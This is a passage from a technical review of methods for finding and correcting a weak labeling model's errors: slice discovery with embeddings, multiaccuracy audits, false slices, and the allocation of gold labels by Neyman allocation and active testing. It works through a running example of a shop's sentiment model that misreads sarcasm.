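Xue and colleagues also turned their formula into a score that depends only on the two models' embeddings, not on labels. It measures the largest gap that any set of labels of a given size could produce. They tested it by varying the supervisor for a fixed student, using 150 small transformers on molecular data, 22 text-embedding models on questions about ethics, and 28 language models on science questions, product reviews and reading comprehension. Supervisors with lower scores tended to produce more accurate students, even when the students were finetuned language models, which the theory doesn't cover. The score also tracked students' errors where the supervisor's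 size did not. It could help the shop choose between two sentiment models, but it cannot identify which reviews a model gets wrong because it is a worst case over all possible labels.

### An independent general-purpose model

The largest comparison of embeddings for slice discovery favors independent models. Eyuboglu and colleagues kept the clustering step of Domino fixed and changed only the embedding. They compared cross-modal models, which learn from inputs paired with text, with unimodal ones, which learn without text. In one set of tests they simulated the audited classifier's predictions, so that errors outside the known slices were random:

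| Data | Cross-modal embedding | Best unimodal embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 57 | 48 |
| Chest X-rays | 77 | 70 |
| Brain recordings | 70 | 53 |

*Precision-at-10, in percent.*

The advantage of learning from text disappeared when Eyuboglu and colleagues audited real photograph classifiers. CLIP did no better than BiT, a large image model trained without text, but both beat the audited classifier's own final-layer activations by nearly 15 percentage points. The benchmark may favor general-purpose embeddings because its slices are categories that people had already named, such as a type of object or a facial attribute. Errors whose cause nobody has named could be easier to find in the classifier's own activations.

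The classifier's activations did much better on slices that broke a correlation the classifier relied on. On chest X-rays, they were competitive with the cross-modal embeddings for these slices but were the worst choice for rare slices and slices with faulty labels. Eyuboglu and colleagues explain that a classifier that uses a misleading feature has to represent it. A supervisor's own activations are therefore a reasonable place to look for errors caused by something it wrongly relies on, such as chest drains in X-rays, but a poor place to look for errors caused by something it ignores, as the shop's model ignores sarcasm.

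Chen and colleagues tested LIGER with four kinds of embedding on recognizing basketball videos. True labels were smoothest in CLIP's embeddings, which also gave the best F1 score, 69.6, ahead of BiT-M (a version of BiT), the standard image classifier ResNet-101, and raw pixels. This is weaker evidence for slice discovery than it seems, because all of LIGER's gain on this task came from copying votes to nearby examples, which depends on smooth true labels.

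Like the choice of model, the wording of a prompt can matter. Another of Chen and colleagues' tasks is to decide whether two people named in a news sentence are married. A sentence that names several people appears once for each pair, often with different labels, but GPT-3 gives every copy the same embedding. To separate the copies, Chen and colleagues added the question "Are [person 1] and [person 2] spouses?" with the names filled in.

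| Text that GPT-3 embeds | F1 |
|---|---|
| Sentence alone | 48.5 |
| Question, then sentence | 50.2 |
| Sentence, then question | 52.2 |

The differences are modest, and the test set contains only about 190 married pairs, but the order of the scores matches the order of smoothness. The shop could try the same approach by adding "Is this customer being sarcastic?" after each review. That would help only if the embedding model can recognize sarcasm and someone already suspects it. A more general question, such as "What does this customer really think?", would not require that suspicion.

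The best representation can also depend on the classifier that uses it. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to recognize slices of online comments from the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. They compared the raw activations with features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. On a slice called "disagree", a linear classifier reached 83.0% accuracy with the sparse features and 1,000 labels, and 81.0% with the raw activations and 3,500 labels. A small neural network did better with the raw activations (85.8%) than with the sparse features (82.2%). These figures are somewhat optimistic because they are the highest test accuracies reached during each run. They also measure how well a classifier recognizes a slice that people had defined,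 not whether it can find a supervisor's errors.

### Comparing embeddings on held-out gold labels

Since no candidate is best everywhere, a team should test several on its own gold set. The test can build on the method of Jain and colleagues, who train a linear classifier for each class on CLIP embeddings to separate the audited model's errors from its correct answers. The classifier's accuracy on held-out examples measures how consistent the errors are. When they planted a correlation between age and gender in the celebrity photographs, this accuracy closely tracked the correlation's strength. Of the images the method flagged as likely errors, 89% showed older women or younger men, the groups the model did poorly on, although these groups made up only 33% of the data.

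Jain and colleagues kept CLIP fixed and used the score to compare datasets. A team can instead keep the gold set fixed and compare embeddings:

1. Embed the gold examples with each candidate model, and reduce every embedding to the same small number of dimensions, using principal components computed on the pool.
2. Mark each gold example by whether its weak label is wrong.
3. Divide the gold set into five parts. For each part, train a linear probe on the other four to predict which weak labels are wrong, and score the examples in the part left out.
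4. Compute the AUC of these held-out scores for each embedding.

Jain and colleagues train one classifier for each true class, but the pool has no true labels, so the team would train one for each weak label instead. Each probe could then use an embedding that captures the customer's opinion, as in the third column of figures in the earlier table, but it would have only about 100 gold reviews, 18 of them with wrong weak labels. If an embedding captures sarcasm directly, a single probe for all the reviews would make better use of the data, so both approaches are worth trying. The comparison should also include the supervisor's confidence, because an embedding that predicts errors no better than confidence isn't worth the effort.

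With 200 gold labels, the test can detect only large differences between embeddings. At an AUC of 0.75, the standard error is about 0.05. A perfect sarcasm detector would score 0.85 on the shop's reviews, so the shop could tell it apart from a useless embedding but probably not from one that scores 0.80. Trying many combinations of model, layer and token makes a high score by luck more likely. The best of 20 useless embeddings would score about 0.60 if their scores were independent, so a team should either compare only a few combinations or set aside some gold labels to check the winner.

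A good score means the embedding contains information about the errors, but clustering may still miss it, as in the example with 128 dimensions. The shop could cluster the reviews with the best-scoring embedding and check whether the clusters' error rates differ on gold reviews that it didn't use to choose the embedding. If they don't, it could use the probe's predictions to define the slice instead, for example by taking the 20% of the pool with the highest predicted chance of error.

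## Errors that form no coherent group, and groups that are not real

If the supervisor's error rate is the same in every cluster, the errors may have no pattern, or they may have one that the clusters don't capture. With few gold labels, some clusters will look bad by chance, and a team can mistake them for real groups of errors.

### Multiaccuracy

Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018), in *Multiaccuracy*, give an exact definition of errors that an audit cannot see. Let $y(x)$ be 1 if a review is truly positive and 0 if it is negative, and let $f(x)$ be the predicted probability that it is positive. The residual $f(x)-y(x)$ measures how far the prediction is too high. A test is any function $c(x)$ with values between −1 and 1, such as one that equals 1 for reviews that mention delivery and 0 for the rest. The predictions are multiaccurate for a family of tests $\mathcal C$ if every test in the family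 satisfies

$$E\big[c(x)\,(f(x)-y(x))\big]\le\alpha.$$

If the family also contains the negative of each test, the condition covers predictions that are too low as well as too high. When the condition holds for a small $\alpha$, the residual is nearly uncorrelated with every test in the family, so those tests cannot detect the errors. A richer family might detect them. Requiring the condition for every possible test would mean learning the true labels exactly, which is impossible from a small sample.

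For the shop, $f$ could be the probability implied by the global noise matrix, which is 0.82 for a positive weak label and 0.18 for a negative one. If the supervisor erred at random 18% of the time, these probabilities would be right on average in every group, and an audit would correctly find nothing.

Whether the audit detects the errors on sarcastic reviews depends on which tests it uses. Half of these reviews have a positive weak label, but only 30% of that half are truly positive, so the prediction is too high by 0.52. In the other half it is too low by 0.52. A test that equals 1 for every sarcastic review therefore gives zero, because the errors cancel. A test that equals 1 only for sarcastic reviews with a positive weak label, which make up a tenth of the pool, gives 0.1 × 0.52 = 0.052. Kim and colleagues search separately among predicted positives and predicted negatives, since the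 two kinds of error may have different causes. Without that split, the audit could miss the errors on sarcastic reviews.

### The audit-and-correct loop

The same tests can also correct the predictions, without dividing the inputs into slices:

1. Train a simple model $h$, such as a linear regression or a shallow decision tree, to predict the residual on gold examples. Do this for all the examples, for the predicted positives and for the predicted negatives.
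2. Keep the version of $h$ with the largest average value of $h(x)(f(x)-y(x))$. If that value is at most $\alpha$, stop.
3. Otherwise, lower the predictions where $h$ is positive and raise them where it is negative, using $f_{t+1}(x)\propto e^{-\eta h(x)}f_t(x)$, where $\eta$ sets the size of the step.
4. Repeat with fresh gold examples.

For sarcastic reviews with a positive weak label, the loop would move the prediction from 0.82 toward 0.30, which reverses the label. For ordinary reviews with the same weak label, it would move the prediction toward 0.95. This is close to having a separate noise matrix for each slice, except that groups can overlap and a review can belong partly to a group.

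Kim and colleagues tested the loop on a classifier that labeled faces as male or female. On a balanced set of photographs, the classifier mislabeled 39.8% of darker-skinned women. Five rounds of auditing with 855 labeled faces, and no information about skin color, cut that error rate to 12.5%. Retraining the network's last layers on the same faces cut it to 6.8%, but retraining requires access to the network. The loop also did better than retraining when there were fewer labeled faces.

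A "do no harm" theorem limits the damage to groups that already had low error rates. If the auditor checks a group, that group's error rate can rise to at most three times its original value plus a margin. This bound still allows some harm. On a second set of faces, the error rate fell from 23.1% to 11.3% for women but rose from 0.7% to 3.2% for men.

The loop also needs many gold labels. With all 200 labels, the shop's estimate of 0.052 would have a standard error of 0.015, so the signal would be clear. If the labels were split over five rounds of 40 fresh examples, the standard error in each round would be 0.034, and the same signal could easily be due to chance. When labels are scarce, Kim and colleagues suggest reusing one batch and adding noise to reduce overfitting.

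### Why no audit can check every group

Errors can concentrate in combinations of properties that look harmless separately. Suppose a supervisor mislabeled 36% of long hotel reviews and 36% of short restaurant reviews, and made no other errors. If the four combinations of length and subject were equally common, the error rate would be 18% for long reviews, short reviews, hotel reviews and restaurant reviews alike. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) opens with a similar example, in which a classifier treats each race and each gender equally but accepts only Black men and white women. An auditor could check every combination of a few properties, but 30 yes-or-no properties define more than a billion groups.

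Kearns and colleagues proved that finding an unfairly treated group in a rich family of groups is computationally equivalent to weak agnostic learning, which means finding a rule that predicts an outcome better than chance even if no rule in the family predicts it perfectly. For errors, the two problems are linked because membership in a group with more errors than average helps to predict errors, and any rule that predicts errors defines such a group. Under standard assumptions, no algorithm can always solve this problem in polynomial time, even for groups defined by simple combinations of properties or by a linear threshold. The proof concerns a classifier that outputs yes half the time, but the same argument applies to errors if the auditor gives wrong and right labels equal total weight.

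This is a worst case, and ordinary methods often do much better. Kearns and colleagues used linear regression to audit classifiers on crime data with 18 protected attributes and found groups with unequal false positive rates. They also note that the number of labels an audit needs grows far more slowly than the number of groups. A shop with 200 gold labels would run out of labels long before it ran out of computing power. But unless the shop checked every group in the family, when a search finds no error slice it can conclude only that this search failed.

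### Four kinds of error that clustering misses

A single noise matrix suits random labeling errors, because separate matrices for each cluster would estimate the same numbers from less data. A trust score could not predict which labels are wrong, so filtering by it would shrink the training set without lowering the error rate.

**Errors near the decision boundary** arise on lukewarm reviews, such as "It does the job, I suppose." The chance of a wrong label rises gradually toward 50% as the opinion becomes more balanced. Clusters based on subject matter would each contain some of these reviews, so they would have similar error rates. Correcting with a single matrix does little harm as long as most labels are right for each kind of review. If a kind of truly positive review gets positive labels 60% of the time, the corrected student calls it positive with probability (0.60 − 0.18)/0.64, or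 about 0.66. Trust scores can do better because the supervisor is often less confident on such reviews, but a strict filter would remove the examples that show the student where the boundary lies.

The supervisor may also put the boundary in the wrong place, for instance by marking every lukewarm review negative. Its errors then fall in a narrow band of scores and appear in every subject cluster. A multiaccuracy audit could find this band if its tests included the supervisor's own score, and the correction would reverse the labels there.

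**Errors that depend on a feature the embedding omits** do the most damage, because they look random to the auditor but the student can still learn them. If the shop's embedding doesn't represent sarcasm, the cluster matrices are noisy copies of the global one, and a trust score trained on that embedding is nearly constant. A student that recognizes sarcasm still learns the errors. Someone who read the mislabeled gold reviews would probably still notice the sarcasm. The choice of representation also mattered in the tests by Kim and colleagues. The error rate for darker-skinned women fell to 12.5% when they audited with an independently trained embedding, but only to 17.0% when they used activations from the classifier's second-to-last layer.

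**Some groups may be too rare** to appear in the gold set. If 50 of the 10,000 reviews are in a language the supervisor can't read, a random gold set of 200 reviews has about a 37% chance of including none of them. A cluster matrix would treat them like the rest of their cluster, and a trust score would treat them like whatever gold reviews they resemble.

Rare inputs are also hard to correct even when the noise matrix is right. Liu (2021), in *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise*, compares loss correction with memorizing the weak labels, for an input that appears $l$ times with independent errors. Correction very probably helps when $l$ is large, but when $l$ is small there is a real chance that it makes predictions worse. Suppose three near-identical reviews each have an 18% chance of a wrong label. The chance that exactly two are wrong is 8%. In that case, a student that memorizes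 the labels gives the wrong class a probability of 67%, and correction raises it to 76%. With 30 such reviews, a wrong majority would be extremely unlikely. According to Liu, the effect of one input on total error grows roughly with $l^2$, so a rare group barely affects average accuracy, even if the student's predictions for it are very poor.

### Scattered errors in a 2026 benchmark

Errors can also be scattered across many kinds of input but share the same wrong answer. In *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026) built 90 sets of noisy labels for photographs, handwritten digits and census records. They damaged each input, for example by blurring a photograph or deleting a value from a record, and had several classifiers label the damaged copy. A student could then train on the undamaged inputs with these labels.

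In every setting tested, the label probabilities varied between inputs of the same true class, which would not happen under class-dependent noise. For many kinds of damage to photographs, this variation first rose with severity and then leveled off or fell, because very badly damaged images tend to get similar labels. More noise therefore doesn't always mean more dependence on the input.

Islam and colleagues also compared their labels with an older benchmark in which imperfect models label undamaged photographs. They tested two popular methods that treat high training loss as a sign of a wrong label. Co-Teaching trains two networks, each on low-loss examples selected by the other, and DivideMix treats high-loss examples as unlabeled.

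| Source of the labels | Wrong labels | Plain training | Co-Teaching | DivideMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imperfect models | 47.8 | 63.3 | 65.8 | 57.8 |
| Photographs with pixel noise | 49.2 | 60.6 | 44.9 | 45.8 |
| Photographs with low contrast | 47.3 | 59.1 | 42.8 | 45.2 |

*Share of wrong labels and student's accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percent.*

The failures probably occurred because the wrong labels were concentrated in one class. Pixel noise raised the share of images labeled "frog" by 22 percentage points, and only 24% of the images with that label were frogs. Variation within classes doesn't explain the failures, since it was slightly lower for the low-contrast labels (0.140) than for the imperfect models' labels (0.152). Islam and colleagues suggest that wrong labels become easy to learn because they fit the damaged image. But the students in the table trained on undamaged images,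 so the concentration probably matters more.

A team with gold labels can easily find this pattern by grouping examples by their weak label. In a random sample of 200 images, about 64 would be labeled "frog", and only about 15 of those would be frogs. A global noise matrix would also capture much of the pattern, although the benchmark's tests included no matrix-based method. When about 20% of the labels were wrong, close to the shop's 18%, Co-Teaching did as well on the new labels as on the older ones.

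### False slices and splitting the gold set

Suppose now that the shop's errors really are random, and that it divides its 200 gold reviews among 20 clusters, with 10 in each. Every cluster has a true error rate of 18%. The chance that at least half of the labels checked in a given cluster are wrong is

$$\sum_{k=5}^{10}\binom{10}{k}\,0.18^k\,0.82^{10-k}\approx 0.021.$$

With 20 clusters, the chance that at least one looks this bad is $1-0.979^{20}$, or about 35%. On average, the worst-looking cluster has an observed error rate of 43%, and the chance that some cluster looks mostly wrong is 7%. If the shop reversed the 500 weak labels in that cluster, it would correct about 90 and make about 410 wrong, raising the error rate of the whole pool from 18% to about 21%.

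A team therefore can't use the same gold labels to find a slice and to measure its error rate. Ten fresh gold labels from the worst-looking cluster would on average show the true error rate of 18%. The bias is worse when a method uses the errors to form the groups, as Domino does. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that is right on 90% of photographs of zebras with people. A method that returns only the other 10% would suggest that the classifier always fails on such photographs. Kearns and colleagues observe that, in the extreme case, anyone could accuse an imperfect classifier of mistreating the "group" of people it misclassified.

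Splitting the gold set, as in the earlier procedure for assigning pool examples to slices, also protects against false slices. The shop could use five labels per cluster to look for slices and the other five to check them, and act only if at least three are wrong both times. This would cut the chance of a false slice from 35% to about 4%, but the shop would also miss more real slices. A cluster with a true error rate of 70% would pass both checks 70% of the time, compared with 95% for the single check of ten. The shop could get similar protection without a split by requiring at least seven of the ten labels to be wrong. The chance of a false slice would then be about 1%, and the chance of catching the real one 65%. But the single check works only if the shop formed the clusters without looking at the errors, and the selected clusters' observed error rates would still be too high on average.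 A team could also collect more gold labels only in the suspicious clusters.

### A decoy-calibrated audit

Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, combine a split with a direct measurement of what chance can produce. Their method, JANUS, starts from a fixed list of yes-or-no properties, such as whether a question is long, and measures the difference in error rate between examples with and without each one. It then shuffles the yes and no values among the examples to create decoys, fake properties that cover as many examples as the real ones but have no connection to the errors.

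If $L$ real properties and $K$ decoys enter the comparison, and $R(\tau)$ and $D(\tau)$ of them show a difference of at least $\tau$, the estimated share of false findings is

$$\frac{(L/K)\,D(\tau)}{\max(1,R(\tau))}.$$

For example, if 4 of 200 decoys pass, we expect 0.2 of 10 real properties to pass by chance. If 6 real properties pass, the estimated share that passed by chance is 0.2 out of 6, or about 3%. JANUS uses the lowest threshold that keeps this estimate at or below 10%. Each property that passes must then show a difference of at least 10 percentage points, in the same direction, on held-out examples.

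The researchers audited answers from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model from Anthropic. In the first of three audits, they built 160 questions about linked tables, some of which needed a longer chain of lookups. The model was wrong on 65% of the longer-chain questions and 7.5% of the others. JANUS confirmed six properties, five of which were versions of this pattern. It confirmed none on samples from two public benchmarks. In one of these samples, SliceLine, which searches combinations of properties for high error rates, found groups with error rates of 85% to 93%, compared with 51% overall. In a separate analysis of that benchmark, only one property stood out from the decoys, and its difference fell from 36 points to 5 on held-out examples.

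The decoys offered little advantage over standard statistics. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a common correction for testing many hypotheses, selected the same six properties and also found nothing on the public benchmarks. When Repantis and colleagues shuffled the errors so that no pattern could be real, JANUS confirmed at least one property in up to 8.5% of audits, compared with at most 1.6% for Benjamini–Hochberg with the same held-out check. Using 1,000 decoys instead of 100 lowered JANUS's highest rate to about 4%.

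These audits could also easily miss real patterns. In simulations with the same sample sizes, JANUS confirmed a true difference of 15 points less than 10% of the time. It reached a confirmation rate of about 80% only when the difference was 36 to 47 points. The shop's difference of 65 points is well above that range, but JANUS could find it only if someone had put sarcasm on the list.

### Tests of slice discovery methods

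To count both missed and false slices, researchers need to know every real one. Plumb and colleagues built SpotCheck for this purpose. It generates simple images of colored shapes and trains a classifier to detect squares. They mislabeled every training image that had certain combinations of features, so the classifier failed on one to three known groups, or blind spots, and was almost perfect elsewhere. They also introduced PlaneSpot, which compresses the classifier's embeddings to two dimensions, adds the classifier's confidence as a third, and clusters the result.

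| Method | Blind spots found, synthetic | False groups, synthetic | Blind spots found, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 43 | 3 | 9 |
| Spotlight | 79 | 9 | 14 |
| Domino | 64 | 7 | 38 |
| PlaneSpot | 88 | 2 | 48 |

*Averages over 100 synthetic and 65 photographic tests, in percent. Barlow is an older method based on decision trees.*

All the methods found a smaller share of the blind spots when a classifier had more of them, often because they merged several into one group. Most also did worse on more narrowly defined blind spots. The methods scored much lower on photographs, even though Plumb and colleagues relaxed the criteria for a match. They could not count false groups on photographs, because a classifier trained on real photographs may have blind spots that nobody planted. The low rates of false groups on synthetic images are weak evidence, because the classifiers made almost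 no errors outside the blind spots, which left little from which a false group could form. The shop's supervisor, by contrast, makes 400 scattered errors on ordinary reviews, and false groups could form from those.

PlaneSpot lost its lead on Domino's benchmark. Yu and colleagues found that its precision-at-10 was between 18% and 29%, the lowest of four methods and well below Domino's. A team therefore can't assume that a method that does well on one benchmark will find its own weak supervisor's errors.

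People also have to interpret the groups, and *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested whether they do so correctly. The researchers showed 15 computer science students groups of photographs from Domino, PlaneSpot and a baseline that picked misclassified photographs at random. For each group, the students described where the classifier failed. The researchers then collected other photographs that matched the description, and counted the description as correct if the classifier's accuracy on those photographs was at least 20 percentage points below its average. The students' descriptions were correct 73% of the time for Domino, 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for the baseline. Only Domino's advantage over the baseline was statistically significant.

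Coherent groups were no more likely to be real. When a student's description matched at least 15 of the 20 photographs in a group from Domino or PlaneSpot, it was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions of groups from those two methods. Johnson and colleagues think this happens because the methods select errors. Twenty misclassified photographs of broccoli on pizza may suggest that the classifier struggles with broccoli on pizza, even if it does equally well on broccoli elsewhere. The three students who viewed the same group also gave equivalent descriptions only a quarter of the time.

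The shop should therefore treat "sarcastic reviews" as a hypothesis about where the weak labels fail, even if every review in a discovered slice is sarcastic. It could test this by collecting sarcastic reviews from outside that slice, without considering whether their weak labels seem right, and then checking those labels by hand.

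## Where to spend additional gold labels

Once the shop suspects that its supervisor misreads sarcasm, it has to decide which reviews to label next. A random sample gives every kind of review a chance to appear, including kinds the supervisor mislabels for reasons nobody has thought of. If the shop concentrates on sarcastic reviews, it measures the supervisor's error rate on them more precisely but learns less about the rest of the pool.

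The best way to divide additional gold labels depends on whether the shop wants to estimate the overall error rate, decide whether to flip the labels in a slice, or find new slices. The table compares four ways to divide 200 gold labels, assuming the shop can tell which reviews are sarcastic before labeling them. The last column covers the earlier example of 50 reviews in a language the supervisor can't read, none of them sarcastic.

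| Sarcastic / other labels | Standard error, overall error rate | Standard error, sarcastic slice | Chance of missing the foreign-language reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 / 160 | 2.0 | 7.2 | 37% |
| 69 / 131 | 1.9 | 5.5 | 44% |
| 100 / 100 | 2.0 | 4.6 | 53% |
| 150 / 50 | 2.6 | 3.7 | 73% |

*Standard errors in percentage points.*

As the shop puts more of its labels into the slice, the chance of finding something new falls steadily, but the precision of the overall estimate barely changes until well over half of the labels are there. A random sample of 200 that ignores the slices has a standard error of 2.7 points, so knowing the slices matters more for the overall estimate than how the shop divides its labels between them.

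### Neyman allocation

The second row of the table follows Neyman allocation, a classical rule that minimizes the standard error of an overall average. With $L$ labels in total, slice $h$ gets

$$n_h = L\,\frac{W_h S_h}{\sum_j W_j S_j},$$

where $W_h$ is the slice's share of the pool and $S_h$ is the standard deviation of the outcome within it. For an error rate $e$, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{e(1-e)}$, which is 0.46 for sarcastic reviews and 0.22 for the others. Multiplying by the shares of 0.2 and 0.8 gives 0.092 and 0.174, so sarcastic reviews should get 34% of the labels. That is 69 of 200, compared with 40 under proportional sampling, and it cuts the standard error of the slice's error rate from 0.072 to 0.055.

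The rule favors slices where outcomes are mixed, which are not always the worst ones. If every weak label in a slice were wrong, a few gold labels would be enough to show this. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) applies the same idea to human review of a language model's ratings, and finds that uneven allocation saves the most reviews when the model predicts human ratings well on some dimensions and poorly on others. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026) describes a version for individual examples, in which each example's chance of selection is proportional to the square root of its contribution to the variance.

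After an uneven allocation, the gold set no longer resembles the pool. On average, the 69 sarcastic reviews include 48 wrong weak labels and the other 131 include 7, so a simple count would put the error rate at 27% instead of 18%. The shop has to weight each slice's error rate by its share of the pool, which brings the estimate back to 18%. Equivalently, it can count each sarcastic gold label as 2,000/69, or about 29, reviews and each of the others as about 61. The shop also needs these importance weights to estimate a global noise matrix.

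### When the error rates are unknown

Neyman allocation depends on the error rates that the gold labels are supposed to measure, so the shop could first estimate those rates with a pilot. Suppose the pilot uses 40 labels, 8 on sarcastic reviews and 32 on the rest. There is a 19% chance that none of the 32 ordinary reviews has a wrong weak label. Their estimated standard deviation would then be zero, and the rule would assign all the remaining gold labels to sarcastic reviews.

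Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested such allocations on language-model outputs that people had already judged. They hid the human judgments and revealed only those for the outputs each method selected. They also sorted the outputs into ten bins by an automatic score. Sampling from each bin in proportion to its size worked well. On the preference datasets, sampling without the bins gave a mean squared error 7% to 62% higher.

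Uneven allocation was less reliable. When Liu and colleagues estimated each bin's standard deviation from the automatic scores, the error fell for 13 of 19 question-answering systems, but the changes ranged from a 50% reduction to a 72% increase. In the worst case, scores in the top bin were close to 1, so its estimated standard deviation was low and the rule cut its labels from 25 to 5, even though people had judged 23% of the answers in that bin to be unsupported. A weak supervisor that is confident in its wrong labels would cause the same problem.

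Using a fifth of the labels for a pilot did not fix this. For all 19 systems, allocating by the pilot's results did worse than allocating by the scores. Averaging the two allocations beat the scores alone for 17 systems, but for only one of eight configurations on the preference data. With the averaged allocation, nominal 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time. One reason is that the pilot's results affect how many more labels each bin gets, and therefore how much the pilot labels count in that bin's average. Liu and colleagues recommend starting with proportional sampling within bins. For the shop, that means 40 and 160, unless it has a separate reason to measure the sarcastic slice more precisely.

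Past data can sometimes replace a pilot. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) uses earlier surveys that both people and a language model answered to predict which new questions will need the most human responses. Another safeguard is to mix uneven sampling with uniform sampling. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, choose the mixture by estimating how large the model's errors are, while allowing for mistakes in those estimates. They prove that, with enough data and an accurate estimate of the best mixture, the result has no more variance than either kind of sampling alone, but this may not hold with only 200 labels. When Liu and colleagues adapted the method to their question-answering data, it beat uniform sampling with the same pilot for 18 of 19 systems but beat proportional sampling within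 bins for only four.

### Active testing

Active testing chooses individual examples instead of setting a quota for each slice. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, use a surrogate, a separate model that predicts the true labels, to estimate the loss on every unlabeled example. They draw the next example at random, with higher probabilities where the expected loss is higher, and can then retrain the surrogate on the new label. If the pool has $N$ examples, the budget is $M$ labels and the $m$-th example had probability $q$ of being drawn, its loss gets the weight

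$$1+\frac{N-M}{N-m}\cdot\frac{u-q}{q},$$

where $u=1/(N-m+1)$ is the probability it would have had if every example not yet labeled were equally likely. The average of the weighted losses is an unbiased estimate of the average loss over the pool. Under uniform sampling every weight is 1. A review with a tenth of the uniform probability gets a weight of about 10, so if its weak label turned out to be wrong, that one review would add about 5 percentage points to the shop's estimated error rate. For this reason, Kossen and colleagues give every example a minimum probability.

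On standard image classifiers, sampling guided by a surrogate model needed only a quarter to a half as many labels as random sampling for the same precision. The choice of surrogate mattered a great deal. For a network trained on 250 clothing images, sampling by the network's own uncertainty did worse than random sampling. A random forest, a much simpler model, gave the best results because its mistakes differed from the network's. The shop should therefore not rely on its supervisor's confidence to choose which reviews to label.

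The sampling rule also matters when the outcome is either right or wrong. If the shop sampled reviews in proportion to their error rates, 70% and 5%, it would draw few ordinary reviews, and each error among them would have a weight of 3.6. The standard error would be 2.7 points, no better than with random sampling. In *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026) instead use the root mean square of the expected loss, which here is the square root of the error rate. That would lower the standard error to 2.1 points, still slightly above the 2.0 from proportional sampling within the two slices.

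Ashouritaklimi and colleagues also use a cheap second labeler to reduce the variance of the overall estimate. For each measured loss, they calculate the second labeler's estimate of that loss minus its average estimate over the pool. They then subtract $\lambda$ times this difference from the measured loss, which leaves the overall estimate unbiased for any fixed $\lambda$. They suggest $\lambda=1$ for a good second labeler and $\lambda=\tfrac12$ as a cautious choice. Suppose the shop uses its second sentiment model, which has the same error rates as the first and errs independently of it within each group, and counts a disagreement between the two as an estimated error. Disagreements and true errors then have a correlation of 0.36. With random sampling, $\lambda=\tfrac12$ would cut the variance by 12%, but $\lambda=1$ would raise it by 22%.

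Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, made the method require less computation by giving a language model a few labeled examples in its prompt and using it as a fixed surrogate. Across four text-classification datasets, this reduced the estimation error by a median of 32% compared with random sampling. The method did badly in one test on movie-review sentiment, which they traced to many incorrect labels in the dataset. Importance weights can magnify mistakes in gold labels, just as they magnify the supervisor's mistakes, so gold labels with large weights are worth rechecking.

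### Searching for confident errors

A team that wants to find new slices needs to discover errors, and precise averages are less important. The hardest errors to find are the ones the model makes with high confidence, often called unknown unknowns. Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, search for them as follows:

1. Keep the inputs that the model assigns to one important class with a confidence above 0.65.
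2. Divide these inputs into groups with similar features and similar confidence, each with a short description.
3. Label one input from every group.
4. Choose the group with the highest value of $\bar u_i+\sqrt{2\log n/n_i}$, label a random member and repeat. Here $\bar u_i$ is the average reward from group $i$ so far, mainly the share of labels that revealed an error, $n_i$ is the number of labels in the group and $n$ is the total.

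The last step is a multi-armed bandit algorithm, which balances returning to groups with many known errors against trying groups with few labels. Lakkaraju and colleagues also give older results less weight as a group runs out of unlabeled members. If the shop had 20 equal clusters, four of them sarcastic, and ignored differences in labeling cost, each sarcastic cluster would get about 25 of 200 labels and each of the others about 6. Without anyone setting the split, about half of the budget would go to the sarcastic clusters and half to exploring the rest.

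In one test, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained a classifier on black dogs and cats of other colors. The bandit repeatedly sampled groups of white dogs and brown dogs, which the classifier mistook for cats, and sampled white cats less often. However, they allowed it to label 20% of the inputs it was searching. The method also assumes that errors cluster in particular regions and that the available features can distinguish them.

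Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, object that this reward is the same for the tenth near-identical error as for the first of a new kind. On a similar set of cat and dog photographs, the first five errors found by an ideal bandit were mostly striped cats near a cage. Their alternative rewards a set of discovered errors $S$ for how well it covers the inputs:

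$$U=\sum_x c_x\,\max_{q\in S}\,\text{sim}(x,q),$$

where $c_x$ is the model's confidence on input $x$. A second error close to a known one adds little. On four datasets, a search that greedily maximized this measure scored 24% to 46% higher on it than the bandit, which was designed to maximize something else.

Bansal and Weld also reported that their search beat labeling the model's least confident predictions. Maurer and Bennette (2018), in *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*, found the opposite on the same datasets. They argue that the coverage measure gives credit for errors near confident predictions, even if the model was not confident about the errors themselves. They prefer to divide the number of errors found by the number expected from the model's confidence. If the shop's model had a confidence of 0.75 on every review, this ratio would be 0.70/0.25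 = 2.8 for sarcastic reviews and 0.2 for ordinary ones, so sarcasm would stand out. A search they designed around overconfidence had the highest typical ratio on two of the four datasets, and all the methods performed about equally well on the other two.

None of these searches gives a reliable error rate for the slices it finds. A cluster whose first few weak labels happen to be correct gets few further gold labels, so its estimated error rate tends to stay too low. A search that picks particular reviews within a cluster, instead of drawing them at random, distorts the estimate further.

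### Labels for slice membership

Annotators can also help define a slice. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang and colleagues ask an annotator whether a comment belongs to a slice, and train a classifier on the answers. They compared several ways to choose the next comment. Uncertainty sampling, which picks the comments the classifier is least sure about, needed fewer labels to reach a given accuracy than random sampling or methods that pick varied comments. On the "disagree" slice, a small neural network came close to the accuracy of full labeling with 250 of 12,504 labels, or 2%.

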